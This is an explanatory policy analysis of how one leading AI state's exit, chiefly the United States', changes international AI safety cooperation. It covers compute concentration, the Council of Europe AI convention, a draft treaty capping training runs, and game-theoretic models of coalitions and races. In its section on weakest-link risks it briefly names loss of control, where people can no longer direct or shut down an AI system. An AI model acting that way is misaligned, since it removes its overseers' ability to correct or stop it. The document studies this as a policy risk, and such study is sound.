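# Estimating how one major state's exit changes international AI safety cooperation

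## What counts as an exit and what it can change

International cooperation on AI safety consists of the scientific reports, joint testing arrangements, declarations and treaties through which governments try to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Only a few of these governments have a leading AI company in their country. When one of those few leaves an arrangement or declines to join it, the others lose its contribution and may then change what they do themselves. Nobody has measured the combined loss for AI, and informed guesses range from almost nothing to almost everything.

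In February 2026 the United States declined to back the second International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on what AI systems can do and how they might cause harm. The United States had backed the first edition a year earlier. The second was still published, with the backing of about thirty countries and international organisations, including China and the European Union.

That decision drew attention because of who made it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but governments have not settled which models qualify. According to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in the Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a US executive order of June 2026 sets up a classified process for deciding this. Compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run the models. A leading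 AI state is one whose companies build the most capable models, which at present means the United States or China. Tanner and colleagues cite figures from the United Nations' scientific panel on AI showing that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15%, and all other countries the remaining 10%. Share of compute is only a rough measure of share of capability, but the gap is so wide that the imprecision hardly matters.

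### Leaving, stepping back and staying in name only

Strictly, an exit is a state's formal withdrawal from an agreement or organisation it had joined. A state steps back when it refuses to sign, ends its support or participates less without formally withdrawing. The United States stepped back from the Safety Report, and most of its moves in AI forums since 2025 have also been steps back. No strong, binding AI safety treaty has existed yet, so no leading AI state has left one, and most of the evidence about such an exit has to come from other fields, such as arms control and climate.

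The distinction matters because other governments see different things in each case. A formal exit ends legal duties on a known date, usually after a notice period that the treaty requires between the announcement and the withdrawal taking effect. Other governments can see the exit coming and can copy it, retaliate, or start filling the gap.

A state that refuses to sign an agreement leaves existing cooperation in place, so the loss is what its signature would have added. That loss may be very small if the state would have behaved the same way regardless. It can be larger than it looks if negotiators weakened the text to win a signature that never came.

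Cuts to funding or staff reduce a state's work without changing its legal position. A change of mission can have a similar effect. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* describes how the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The department also shifted the institute's mission from advancing "the science of AI safety" towards evaluating and enhancing American innovation. The United States stayed in the international network of such institutes, alongside eight other countries and the EU, so a count of members would not show the change.

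Quiet non-compliance, where a state keeps its seat but stops doing what it promised, is neither an exit nor a step back. Safety effort can fall as much as after a withdrawal, but the other members don't know, so they don't adjust. If they find out later, they have lost time and probably some trust in one another's promises too. An open exit may well be better for them.

### What there is to leave

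How much an exit can damage depends on what the arrangement was doing. The Safety Report is shared science. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) explains that 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) each nominated an adviser, while the independent experts who wrote it had full discretion over the content. It makes no specific policy recommendations (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, 2026). So the United States had no obligations to abandon, and the text might have been much the same with its backing. But withholding that backing left the report with less authority, because officials who want to ignore the findings can now point out that the country with most of the compute did not endorse them.

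A testing network could lose more from an exit. Tanner and colleagues note that the US institute has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release, and newer ones, announced in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. If the US institute left the network, the other institutes could still develop test methods together, but they would have only the access to American models that they could negotiate themselves.

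A state can also exit a voluntary declaration, such as the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7, a group of seven large democracies, produced in 2023. The code gives guidance on matters such as cybersecurity and testing for biological threats. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, quotes a former White House adviser who said it was "built heavily upon" promises that AI companies had made to the Biden administration. A government that turns against such a code breaks no law, and its refusal serves mainly as a signal to its own companies and to other governments.

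Binding treaties create legal duties, and one exists for AI (discussed below). Nobody has yet agreed to limit AI development itself, such as by capping the compute a developer may use in a single training run. The closest example Kraus mentions is an understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi on limiting AI in nuclear decisions, which covers military use of AI but not its development. An exit from an actual cap on development would have by far the largest immediate effect of any exit discussed here, because the cap would consist mostly of restraint by the leading AI states.

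*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, cites an OECD count of more than 1,300 national and international AI policies, the vast majority of them non-binding. This skews the current evidence on exits, because a state that leaves an instrument demanding little will appear to have done little harm. It would be a mistake to assume the same of a treaty that demanded a lot.

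### The one binding treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. The convention requires governments to assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people ways to challenge decisions that these systems make about them.

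The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence does not bind anyone yet. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it (Council of Europe, 2024). On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty register showed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026 (Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so four more signatories have to ratify, including at least three member states. The United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed, but China has not, and Hoxtell notes that it took no part in the negotiations.

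The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden. It has not ratified, and the Treaty Database records no renunciation. Only a party can denounce the convention, and a state that has merely signed is not a party, so the United States has nothing to exit from. It does have a limited interim duty. Kritsiotis, in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*, quotes the rule from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it does not intend to join. It is unclear what would breach this duty. *Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention* calls the obligation "relatively vague" and points out that the rule does not define its own limits. Hoxtell considers ratification "highly unlikely" under President Trump. That judgement rests on one interview,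 though it fits the administration's general hostility to international AI rules.

The United States will probably never be a party to the treaty, but it shaped the rules for every state that will be through the negotiations, and a count of withdrawals would not include this influence. According to Hoxtell, the European Commission wanted the treaty to cover private companies by default, with an option for states to exempt them. American negotiators said from the start that they could accept binding rules only for public bodies and firms acting on their behalf. Canada, Japan and the UK sided with the Americans, who largely prevailed. Each party must address the risks from private companies, but it may choose "other appropriate measures" instead of applying the treaty's principles to them. But the United States also wanted the treaty to cover national security uses, partly so that China could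 not join without accepting limits on them. It gave way because the Commission had no mandate to agree.

If the convention were in force and the United States had ratified it, leaving would take between three and four months, because a denunciation takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Leaving would also release very little frontier development from any duty, because the treaty excludes national defence, lets parties exempt national security activities, and mostly leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use. The convention is a reasonable test of whether governments will sign binding AI rules, but it provides almost no evidence about what happens when a leading AI state abandons a strict safety regime.

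### Compared with what?

The direct effect of an exit is the safety effort lost because the leaving state no longer does what the agreement made it do. The indirect effect is the resulting change in other states' effort, which can be a loss or a gain. For example, an agreement might require developers to submit every new model for outside testing. If one state leaves and its developers then submit only half of their new models, the missing tests are the direct effect. Two other governments might respond by relaxing their own rules so that their companies don't fall behind, which would be an indirect loss, or by funding a better testing institute, which would be an indirect gain that offsets part of the damage.

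Both have to be measured against the counterfactual in which the state stayed. Comparing the years before the exit with the years after is misleading because the politics that lead a government to leave an agreement usually weaken its compliance while it is still a member.

Suppose a state honours 90% of its commitments in the year it joins an agreement. A government that dislikes the agreement takes office, and compliance falls to 60%. The state then leaves, and compliance falls to 40%. The estimated effect of the exit is a 50-point drop if measured from the first year, or a 20-point drop if measured from the last year of membership. But if compliance would have fallen to 45% under the same government even had the state stayed, the exit lowered it by only 5 points, and hostile politics caused the rest of the decline. The last-year comparison can also understate the effect. If compliance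 would have held at 90%, and fell to 60% only because officials knew the withdrawal was coming and stopped making an effort, then the exit caused the full 50-point drop, and the last-year comparison misses 30 points of it.

The estimated effect of an exit depends heavily on what "had the state stayed" means. It could mean that the same reluctant government remained a member, perhaps because its legislature blocked the withdrawal, or that voters had chosen a different government that believed in the agreement. Only the first comparison isolates the effect of the exit. The second also includes everything else that an election changes, and will nearly always give a larger estimate.

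Between 2023 and 2025 many democracies turned from talking about AI risk to talking about investment and growth, and the change of president in Washington doesn't explain the whole shift. Kraus ranks the Trump administration as the chief cause but shows that France had turned earlier. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, some 18 months after proposing such rules itself. In the meantime, the French start-up Mistral had raised 105 million euros, and a co-founder who had been a French minister was warning that compliance costs could kill the company. Kraus's evidence is a chronology of statements and bills, so it can't show what fraction of the shift the United States caused.

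An exit can also change the trajectory of cooperation, meaning its path over years, including the agreements that nobody attempts. Cooperation can lapse without anyone withdrawing. In 2024 leading AI companies signed a pledge at the Munich Security Conference to curb the risks AI posed to elections. It expired at the end of that year, and Kraus found no effort at the 2025 conference to replace it. Similarly, diplomats who expect a leading AI state to refuse a treaty may never propose it, or may propose a weaker one. Because these losses leave no withdrawal letter or date, they are the most speculative part of any estimate. An exit could also make a stronger agreement possible. Without the United States in the negotiations, the Commission's tougher version of the Council of Europe treaty might have stood a better chance, although three other governments also opposed it.

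### Where the estimates part ways

People hold four competing views of how much damage an exit does. The bleakest is that an AI safety agreement is useless without a leading AI state, because the most dangerous systems will come from outside it. The second is that one state's exit causes others to leave, so the eventual loss is much larger than the loss from the first departure. The third, more hopeful view is that the remaining states can carry on, using their markets, suppliers and institutes to keep standards up even for companies based elsewhere. The fourth is that an exit reduces safety only a little, because the agreement required little or the state would have taken the same precautions anyway.

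Much of this disagreement is about facts. The effect of an exit depends on how much capability leaves and whether other governments follow. An American exit from a cap on training compute would put most of the world's largest AI supercomputers beyond the cap, whereas the exit of a state with 1% of them would have little effect. Whether the remaining states can compensate depends largely on middle powers, which host no leading developer but have a market, a supplier or diplomatic weight that the leaders need.

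A state that leaves under one president may return under the next, but it is unclear whether that would be soon enough to repair the damage. The UN panel's 2026 report, as Tanner and colleagues summarise it, put the doubling time for the software tasks that AI agents can handle at roughly four to seven months. At that pace, a four-year presidential term would include roughly seven to twelve doublings.

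## The view that an agreement is empty without a leading AI state

A government can regulate AI developers on its own territory and has some influence over foreign developers that want to sell there, but it can't stop a company in another country from training a dangerous model. If nearly all frontier models come from two countries, an agreement that loses one of them leaves much of the danger unaddressed, however many other governments stay.

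The governments that stay in the agreement would have little law to rely on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of twenty middle powers, counting the EU as one. None outside the EU has a binding rule that requires developers of general-purpose models to evaluate those models. Each of these governments has to deal with models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax".

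### Where frontier AI is built

Schwab and colleagues count a jurisdiction as hosting a frontier developer if a company headquartered there has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a Californian AI law. France and Canada are the borderline cases. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada develop general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both companies below the threshold as of 30 July 2026. A dashboard by Poleg, with data to August 2026, attributes nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models to the United States and China. Both sources rely on estimates because developers publish little about their training runs.

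The research group Epoch AI publishes the most detailed data on hardware. According to an estimate it released on 27 October 2026 in *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that the estimate relies mainly on customs records, which work well because manufacturers package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are less powerful models.

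Other estimates give different shares because they count different things. In May 2025 Epoch AI added up the performance of known chip clusters by location, while its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* assigned chips to the companies that owned them at the end of 2025.

| What Epoch AI counted | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of chip clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
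| Computing power of leading chips, by owner | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies only) | just over 5% |
| Computing power of new chips, by destination | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% |

Epoch AI's separate calculation of combined share covers only the five companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, so the full American share by ownership is higher. The UN panel's figures of 75% and 15% match the May 2025 count, so they may be older than they appear.

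The 5% figure for China probably understates what China could do, because it leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). That would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China's share would be near 12%.

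The American lead in capability is much smaller than the lead in hardware. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts US models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, citing a 2026 analysis by Emberson. In October 2026, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, estimated the lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). A month later, the writer Dan Wang gave a range of six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The estimates are close together, though Sullivan's and Wang's are informed judgements rather than measurements, and outsiders can't fully compare the companies' unreleased models. At the UN panel's doubling times, the length of software task that AI agents can handle doubles between one and two times in seven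 months.

So about seven times China's compute has given the United States a lead of well under a year. Compute may matter more in future. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one and argues that this matters more than a few months' lead. As AI systems take over more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once.

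### A treaty designed around two states

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, made the strongest case for this view in a draft treaty published in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is about AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It argues that developers are not on track to make such a system safe, and that governments should prevent anyone from building one until they are, possibly for decades. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit some models had already exceeded, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.

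The United States and China are the only initial members of the executive council that governs the treaty. The council acts by consensus, and either member can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the treaty day to day. Training runs that need approval must get it in writing from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The council's members also fund the regular budget. Other states can join the treaty from the start and might gain council seats later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that the rules can change quickly.

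The design rests on Scher and colleagues' view that a halt has to cover every country to last. If the United States paused alone, they think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think another developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years. They believe the two leading states could together bring in nearly all the others by offering security and access to AI infrastructure to those that join, and by using sanctions where that fails. States that stay outside would get no AI chips. According to the notes to the draft, no agreement would be viable without both the United States and China.

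These catch-up times are rough estimates of how long a follower needs to reach today's frontier, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how far beyond that frontier superintelligence lies. The six-month figure also depends on the assumption that Chinese developers would keep up their pace with no new American models to learn from.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) similarly concludes that inspections need fewer governments to take part when the world's AI chips are more concentrated. This is weak corroboration, since Scher worked on both documents. The earlier document also suggests that treaties may matter less if the United States keeps its lead through export controls and very strong security, because it could then control frontier AI through domestic law alone, at least for a while. An American exit would then do little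 harm unless Washington also dropped its domestic rules.

A council made up of only the United States and China would make an exit worse than it has to be. If the United States left, China would be the only council member, and no American inspector could approve a training run. Other governments might well refuse to let China run the treaty alone. A larger council would survive an exit more easily, but more members would hold a veto. Scher and colleagues accept that fragility in their draft because they think an agreement without either country would fail anyway.

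### How the efforts of different states add up

Whether an agreement is empty without a leading AI state depends partly on how the efforts of separate states combine. Economists who study public goods distinguish three patterns. The simplest is total effort, where contributions add together. Suppose five states supply 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 teams to a joint programme that tests AI models for flaws. If the largest contributor leaves, the programme loses only that state's 40 teams and keeps the other 60.

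When protection depends on the weakest link, the least careful participant sets the level for everyone. The usual example is a sea wall that several landowners build in sections, where water comes in over the lowest section. If all five states keep their safeguards at 90 on a scale of 100, and one leaves and lets its safeguards fall to 10, everyone's protection falls to 10. That state's size doesn't matter, as long as it can build a dangerous model.

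When the outcome depends on the single best effort, only the most successful contributor matters. If five states look for a way to keep powerful AI under control, and one of them finds it and publishes it, all five have it. An exit does no harm if another state would have made the discovery anyway, but it could deprive the remaining states of the whole benefit if the leaving state is the one that makes the discovery and then keeps it secret.

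Loss of control, where people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system, is closest to the weakest-link case. A state's safeguards matter here only if its developers could build such a system, so the argument depends heavily on the concentration of frontier development.

Misuse of open models also depends on the weakest link, because one careless release can be downloaded in every country and nobody can recall it. But more states could release a harmful open model, because it may not need frontier compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴, or 4% and 5% of the Californian threshold. An agreement on open models could therefore fail because of a state that does not lead in AI.

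Within shared safety research, a breakthrough in controlling AI would be a single best effort, while routine testing is closer to total effort. An American exit would not by itself stop American researchers from publishing. The Safety Report and the network of testing institutes are mostly shared safety research, so the claim that an agreement is empty without a leading state fits them poorly and fits a cap on dangerous development much better.

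Even for loss of control, the pure weakest-link case is too pessimistic unless a state outside the agreement is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose five states could each independently cause a catastrophe within a decade, and joining an agreement reduces each state's chance of doing so to 1%. The table shows what happens when one state leaves, using three invented values for the chance that a state outside the agreement causes a catastrophe.

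| Chance from each state outside the agreement | Total risk with no agreement | Total risk if all five stay | Total risk if one leaves | Share of the benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for every state | 67% | 5% | 23% | 29% |
| 95% for every state | almost 100% | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| 20% for the leader, 2% for the others | 26% | 5% | 23% (the leader leaves) | 86% |

The 23% comes from multiplying together each state's chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Four states at 99% and one at 80% give about 77%, which leaves a 23% risk.

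In the first row, an exit reduces the benefit by more than the departing state's one-fifth share, but the agreement still prevents most of the danger. The second row is close to the view of Scher and colleagues, who expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to be disastrous whoever builds it. In the third row, the leader's exit removes most of the benefit because most of the danger was in that state. The exit of one of the smaller states would remove less than 5% of the benefit.

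The view holds only if uncontrolled development almost always ends in catastrophe or one state accounts for nearly all the danger. Experts disagree widely about the first condition. The data on concentration support the second for the United States and China together, but less well for either country alone, because China is only months behind the United States.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is a useful comparison. It has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that people generally credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down, so holdouts did not make it empty. They take little comfort from this because they consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. Someone who thinks the danger from each uncontrolled project is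 serious but well short of certain should find the comparison more reassuring.

### Exits by the United States, China and a chip supplier

An American exit from a cap on training would free the developers that are furthest ahead and have the most hardware from that cap. The remaining members would also struggle to slow them by withholding chips. Stanford HAI attributes over 60% of the world's AI compute to chips from Nvidia and much of the rest to chips from Google and Amazon, all American companies. The main bottleneck outside the United States is chip manufacturing in Taiwan.

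A Chinese exit would free far less compute from the agreement's limits than an American one, and at first China's developers would be working on capabilities that American companies already had. It could still be nearly as serious for loss of control, because a project six months behind the leader can become dangerous six months later. But the other members could do more about a Chinese exit, because they could withhold chips that China would struggle to replace. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that share could fall to around 1% by 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the largest one in the United States. Withholding chips would slow China but not stop it, as the scale of smuggling under the existing American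 controls shows.

Taiwan hosts no frontier developer, so its departure would not directly release any frontier training from a cap. It matters because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Without Taiwan's cooperation, inspectors would lose their best means of tracking new chips, and the damage would grow as factories shipped more of them. Stanford HAI finds that world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips made after Taiwan left would account for about 70% of the world's AI compute a year later. A chip supplier's exit would therefore do much less harm than an American exit in the first month, but it could undermine the whole agreement within a year or two.

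Taiwan's disputed status makes ordinary membership difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its position on nuclear weapons. Taiwan is outside the non-proliferation treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and international inspectors visit its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also includes the United States. A similar arrangement for chips might not survive an American exit, in which case the agreement would lose both the largest AI developer and its ability to monitor new chips. Taiwan does make its own decisions about chips, however. Chen (2026) reports in *Taiwan reportedly weighs tougher AI chip export curbs* that in June 2026 it was considering much stricter limits on exports to China.

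### Why concentration may overstate the loss

A state's share of compute is a poor guide to its share of the risk. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the top frontier developers, so much of America's 72% share has little to do with the training that a cap would cover. A smaller total can also be more dangerous if a government concentrates it. Parrack considers the possibility that China would pool its compute while the United States could not, which might give one Chinese project resources closer to those of a single American developer. The draft treaty evidently doesn't treat risk as proportional to compute either, since it would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025.

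Capabilities also spread, so one that only two countries have today is unlikely to stay with just those two for long. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a level that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which performs about as well on several benchmarks as Grok 4, a model with nearly 90 times as many parameters. However, matching an older model on some tests is much easier than matching the newest one on everything, and the estimates of the US–China gap don't show China drawing level.

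Even with both leading states inside, a cap would need more and more members to keep working, so its protection would be temporary unless the rest of the world joined. A leading state's exit may therefore take away a few years of delay rather than permanent safety, but those years could give researchers the time they need to make the technology safe. Finke adds that if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members, the members might have legal grounds to end the agreement under the Vienna Convention's rule on fundamental changes of circumstances.

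Companies can also make commitments that their governments refuse. For example, companies sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that the code's effects reach beyond Europe, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and keeping a separate version for each market would be expensive. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a few signatures could cover much of the hardware.

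Such commitments could recover much of the testing and disclosure that an American exit would lose. They are much less likely to replace a cap on training, because a company that stopped at the limit would fall behind any rival that had not signed. Scher and colleagues describe AI companies as already facing this problem, and note that Elon Musk has explained his part in the race by saying that it would happen without him. Only a government can impose the same limit on every developer in its territory, so it remains very hard to compensate for the leading state's absence from a cap.

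## The view that one exit leads to others

People who hold this view expect contagion, in which a leading AI state's exit from an agreement causes others to leave. The remaining states might be able to keep the agreement going and still choose not to.

The argument for this view starts from free-riding, in which states benefit from others' restraint without restraining themselves. If one government makes its developers delay a dangerous model, people everywhere are a little safer, including in countries whose developers carry on as before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies this to AI safety, where participants can free-ride on others' investments and struggle to commit for the years or decades that cooperation needs. For example, a 2023 US executive order required companies building powerful AI to share safety details with the government, but the requirement ended after the next change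 of administration.

### Agreements that hold without a court

No court can force a sovereign state to stay in a treaty. In the 1990s, economists asked which environmental treaties would hold together simply because every member did better inside than outside. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, and Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, reached similar answers. Stable agreements exist, but they tend to include only a fraction of the states concerned, and they achieve little when many countries share the problem.

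A stable coalition is a group of states in which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, write these two conditions in symbols. For identical states, let P(k) be the payoff to each member of an agreement with k members, and Q(k) the payoff to each state outside it. The agreement is stable if:

- P(k) ≥ Q(k − 1), so that no member gains by leaving
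- Q(k) ≥ P(k + 1), so that no outsider gains by joining

Suppose several equal states can each supply one unit of restraint, perhaps by capping their developers' training. Each unit gives every state a benefit of 1, but the state that supplies it gives up 3.5. A state that supplied a unit alone would have a net loss of 2.5, so none does. The members of an agreement decide together, and they supply restraint only if each is better off than if they all stopped.

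| Members | Payoff to each member if all restrain | What the members do | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | Stop | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | Restrain | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | Restrain | 5 |

Four states are the smallest group that gains by cooperating, and that group is stable. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop cooperating, and the leaver's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0. A fifth state has no reason to join, because its payoff is 4 outside the group and would be only 1.5 inside. For the same reason, a group of five would lose a member.

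*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives the general rule for this kind of model, which is that the stable number of cooperating states is the smallest whole number greater than the cost divided by the benefit. Under this rule, free-riding does the most damage to the agreements that are most worth having. If 150 states each faced a cost of 149, all 150 would cooperate, but each would gain only 1. At a cost of 3.5, full cooperation would leave each of them 146.5 better off, but only four would cooperate.

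### When a large state leaves

Suppose one large state also contributes 5 units of restraint, then leaves for political reasons unrelated to these payoffs, such as an election.

| | With three small partners | With four small partners |
|---|---|---|
| Total restraint before the exit | 8 | 9 |
| Direct loss | 5 | 5 |
| Indirect loss | 3 | 0 |
| Total restraint after the exit | 0 | 4 |

The large state contributes 5 units in both cases, but its exit ends cooperation when three small states remain and not when four do. The outcomes differ because three states are just below the threshold at which cooperation is worthwhile, and four are just above it.

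The example assumes the original membership, which the model can't fully explain. At 3.5 a unit, the large state loses 17.5 through its restraint and gains only 8 or 9, so it must have had some other reason to join, such as a smaller loss per unit or a greater fear of the danger. The fourth small partner is also hard to explain. McEvoy and Stranlund (2016), in *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*, point out that a single departure from a stable group in this model always leaves the others worse off than if they had never cooperated. A group with a member to spare needs something else to hold it together, such as trade benefits or concern for reputation.

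Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more parties than the minimum they need to come into force. This is only weak evidence that spare members are common, because negotiators may set the legal minimum well above or below the number at which cooperation becomes worthwhile.

Four small states might also stop out of resentment, because they would get 0.5 each while the large state that left would get 4 without contributing. McEvoy and Stranlund found in laboratory experiments that, for a given threshold, profitable groups formed less often when the gap between members and free-riders was wider. In their formula, a state weighs its own gain against the average gap between itself and the others. Here that average is 0.875, because one of the other four states is 3.5 better off and the rest are level. If a state minded each point of that average gap as much as losing 0.6 of a point itself,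 it would rather let the agreement fail. Governments may not behave like laboratory subjects, but politicians do complain about rivals who don't contribute their share.

The burdens of an AI agreement would be far less equal than in this example. Middle powers host no leading developer, so a cap on frontier training would restrict them very little today. They have little reason to follow a leading state out of the agreement, and the direct loss would be small if they did. Exit could spread more easily through enforcement, because a government that withholds chips from a state outside the agreement gives up sales and may stop withholding them if other governments do. But if either the United States or China left, the other's exit would be the next one that mattered most.

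### Whether others make up the loss or add to it

The states in the example either show restraint or don't. Real governments can do a bit more or a bit less, and economists disagree about which they would do after another state's exit. A cut by one state gives the others a reason to do more if their efforts are substitutes, and to do less if they are complements.

Efforts tend to be substitutes when each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The first few tests of a new AI model might find most of its flaws, and later tests only a few more. If one state's institute stops testing, the next test elsewhere becomes more valuable, and another government may decide to pay for it.

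A study for the FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency, gives an example in which members' efforts are complements. Ten identical countries choose how much pollution to cut. Each country outside the agreement cuts 40 units. Each member cuts 40 units times the number of members, because it takes the benefit to the other members into account. The stable agreement has three members cutting 120 units each, and the world total is 640. If one member leaves, it cuts only 40 units, and the remaining two cut 80 each because each now has only one other member to consider. The total falls by 160, and half of that fall comes from the two countries that stayed.

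Complementarity is even stronger where protection depends on the weakest link. *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*, by Caparrós and Finus, compares this case with the ordinary one, in which contributions add up. Once one state lets its safeguards fall, the others still pay for their own but gain no protection from them, so they have good reason to cut back.

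Estimates of the same exit can differ greatly depending on whether the remaining states are assumed to make up for the lost effort or to cut back too. Suppose a departing state takes away 5 units of effort. If the others make up 40% of that, or 2 units, the net loss is 3. If they cut their own effort by 2 units instead, the net loss is 7. The response that makes an exit more damaging also makes it less tempting, because a state is more inclined to leave when it expects others to make up for its exit than when it expects them to cut back.

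### Why a race spreads exits

Like a state that cuts its carbon emissions alone, a state that restrains its AI developers alone bears the cost of a benefit that others share, but it may also fall behind a rival in military and economic power. In the worked example, suppose the large state's exit raises the cost of restraint for the remaining states from 3.5 to 4.2, because its companies start taking customers from theirs. Four small states would then each lose 0.2 by continuing their restraint, so they stop, and cooperation that would otherwise have survived the large state's exit collapses.

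Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early formal model of an AI race. According to the summary in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), competitors in the model spend too little on safety to get ahead, and knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely.

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence. Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would ruin both, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Each state's choice depends heavily on how bad it thinks losing control of AI would be, compared with the gain from winning safely. If this ratio is above one threshold, the state will pause if its rival pauses, and if it is above a second threshold, the state will pause even if its rival races. The second threshold can be higher because pausing reduces the risk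 less when the rival races anyway, and it also makes the rival more likely to win.

One government's exit leads to another's only if the second government is between the two thresholds. A government in that range honours the agreement for as long as the other does, and races once the other stops. If China were in that range, an American exit would end Chinese restraint as well. If China were above both thresholds, it would keep its pause, and the loss would be limited to what American developers did. A state below both would never have kept to the agreement, and would race whether or not anyone else left.

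Pausing is easier to sustain in this model when the winner gains less of an advantage over the loser. It is hardest when the two states are nearly level, because either could win by cutting corners. It is unclear whether the United States and China are nearly level. Their models are months apart, but the gap between their stocks of compute is much larger, and Roussel and colleagues combine both kinds of advantage in a single number. No one has measured where either government stands relative to the thresholds. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, official statements and opinion polls to argue that fear of losing control is rising, but a government can express that fear publicly and still race.

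Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, assume contagion from the start. Their model has two powers, and once one detects that the other has cheated, it abandons the agreement too. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1, and the value of losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If U is the value of winning, p the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and q the first defector's chance of winning, cooperation is stable when:

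U × (1 − p) × q < 1

If the value of winning, U, is 1.5 and p is 10%, a state gains by defecting only if its chance of winning is above 74%. Aarne and Petrie think good monitoring could keep the chance well below that, because the other side would find out quickly and respond. An open exit with a notice period should give even less of a head start than secret cheating. But if U is 2, the threshold falls to 56%, and a state with a large lead might easily believe its chance is higher than that.

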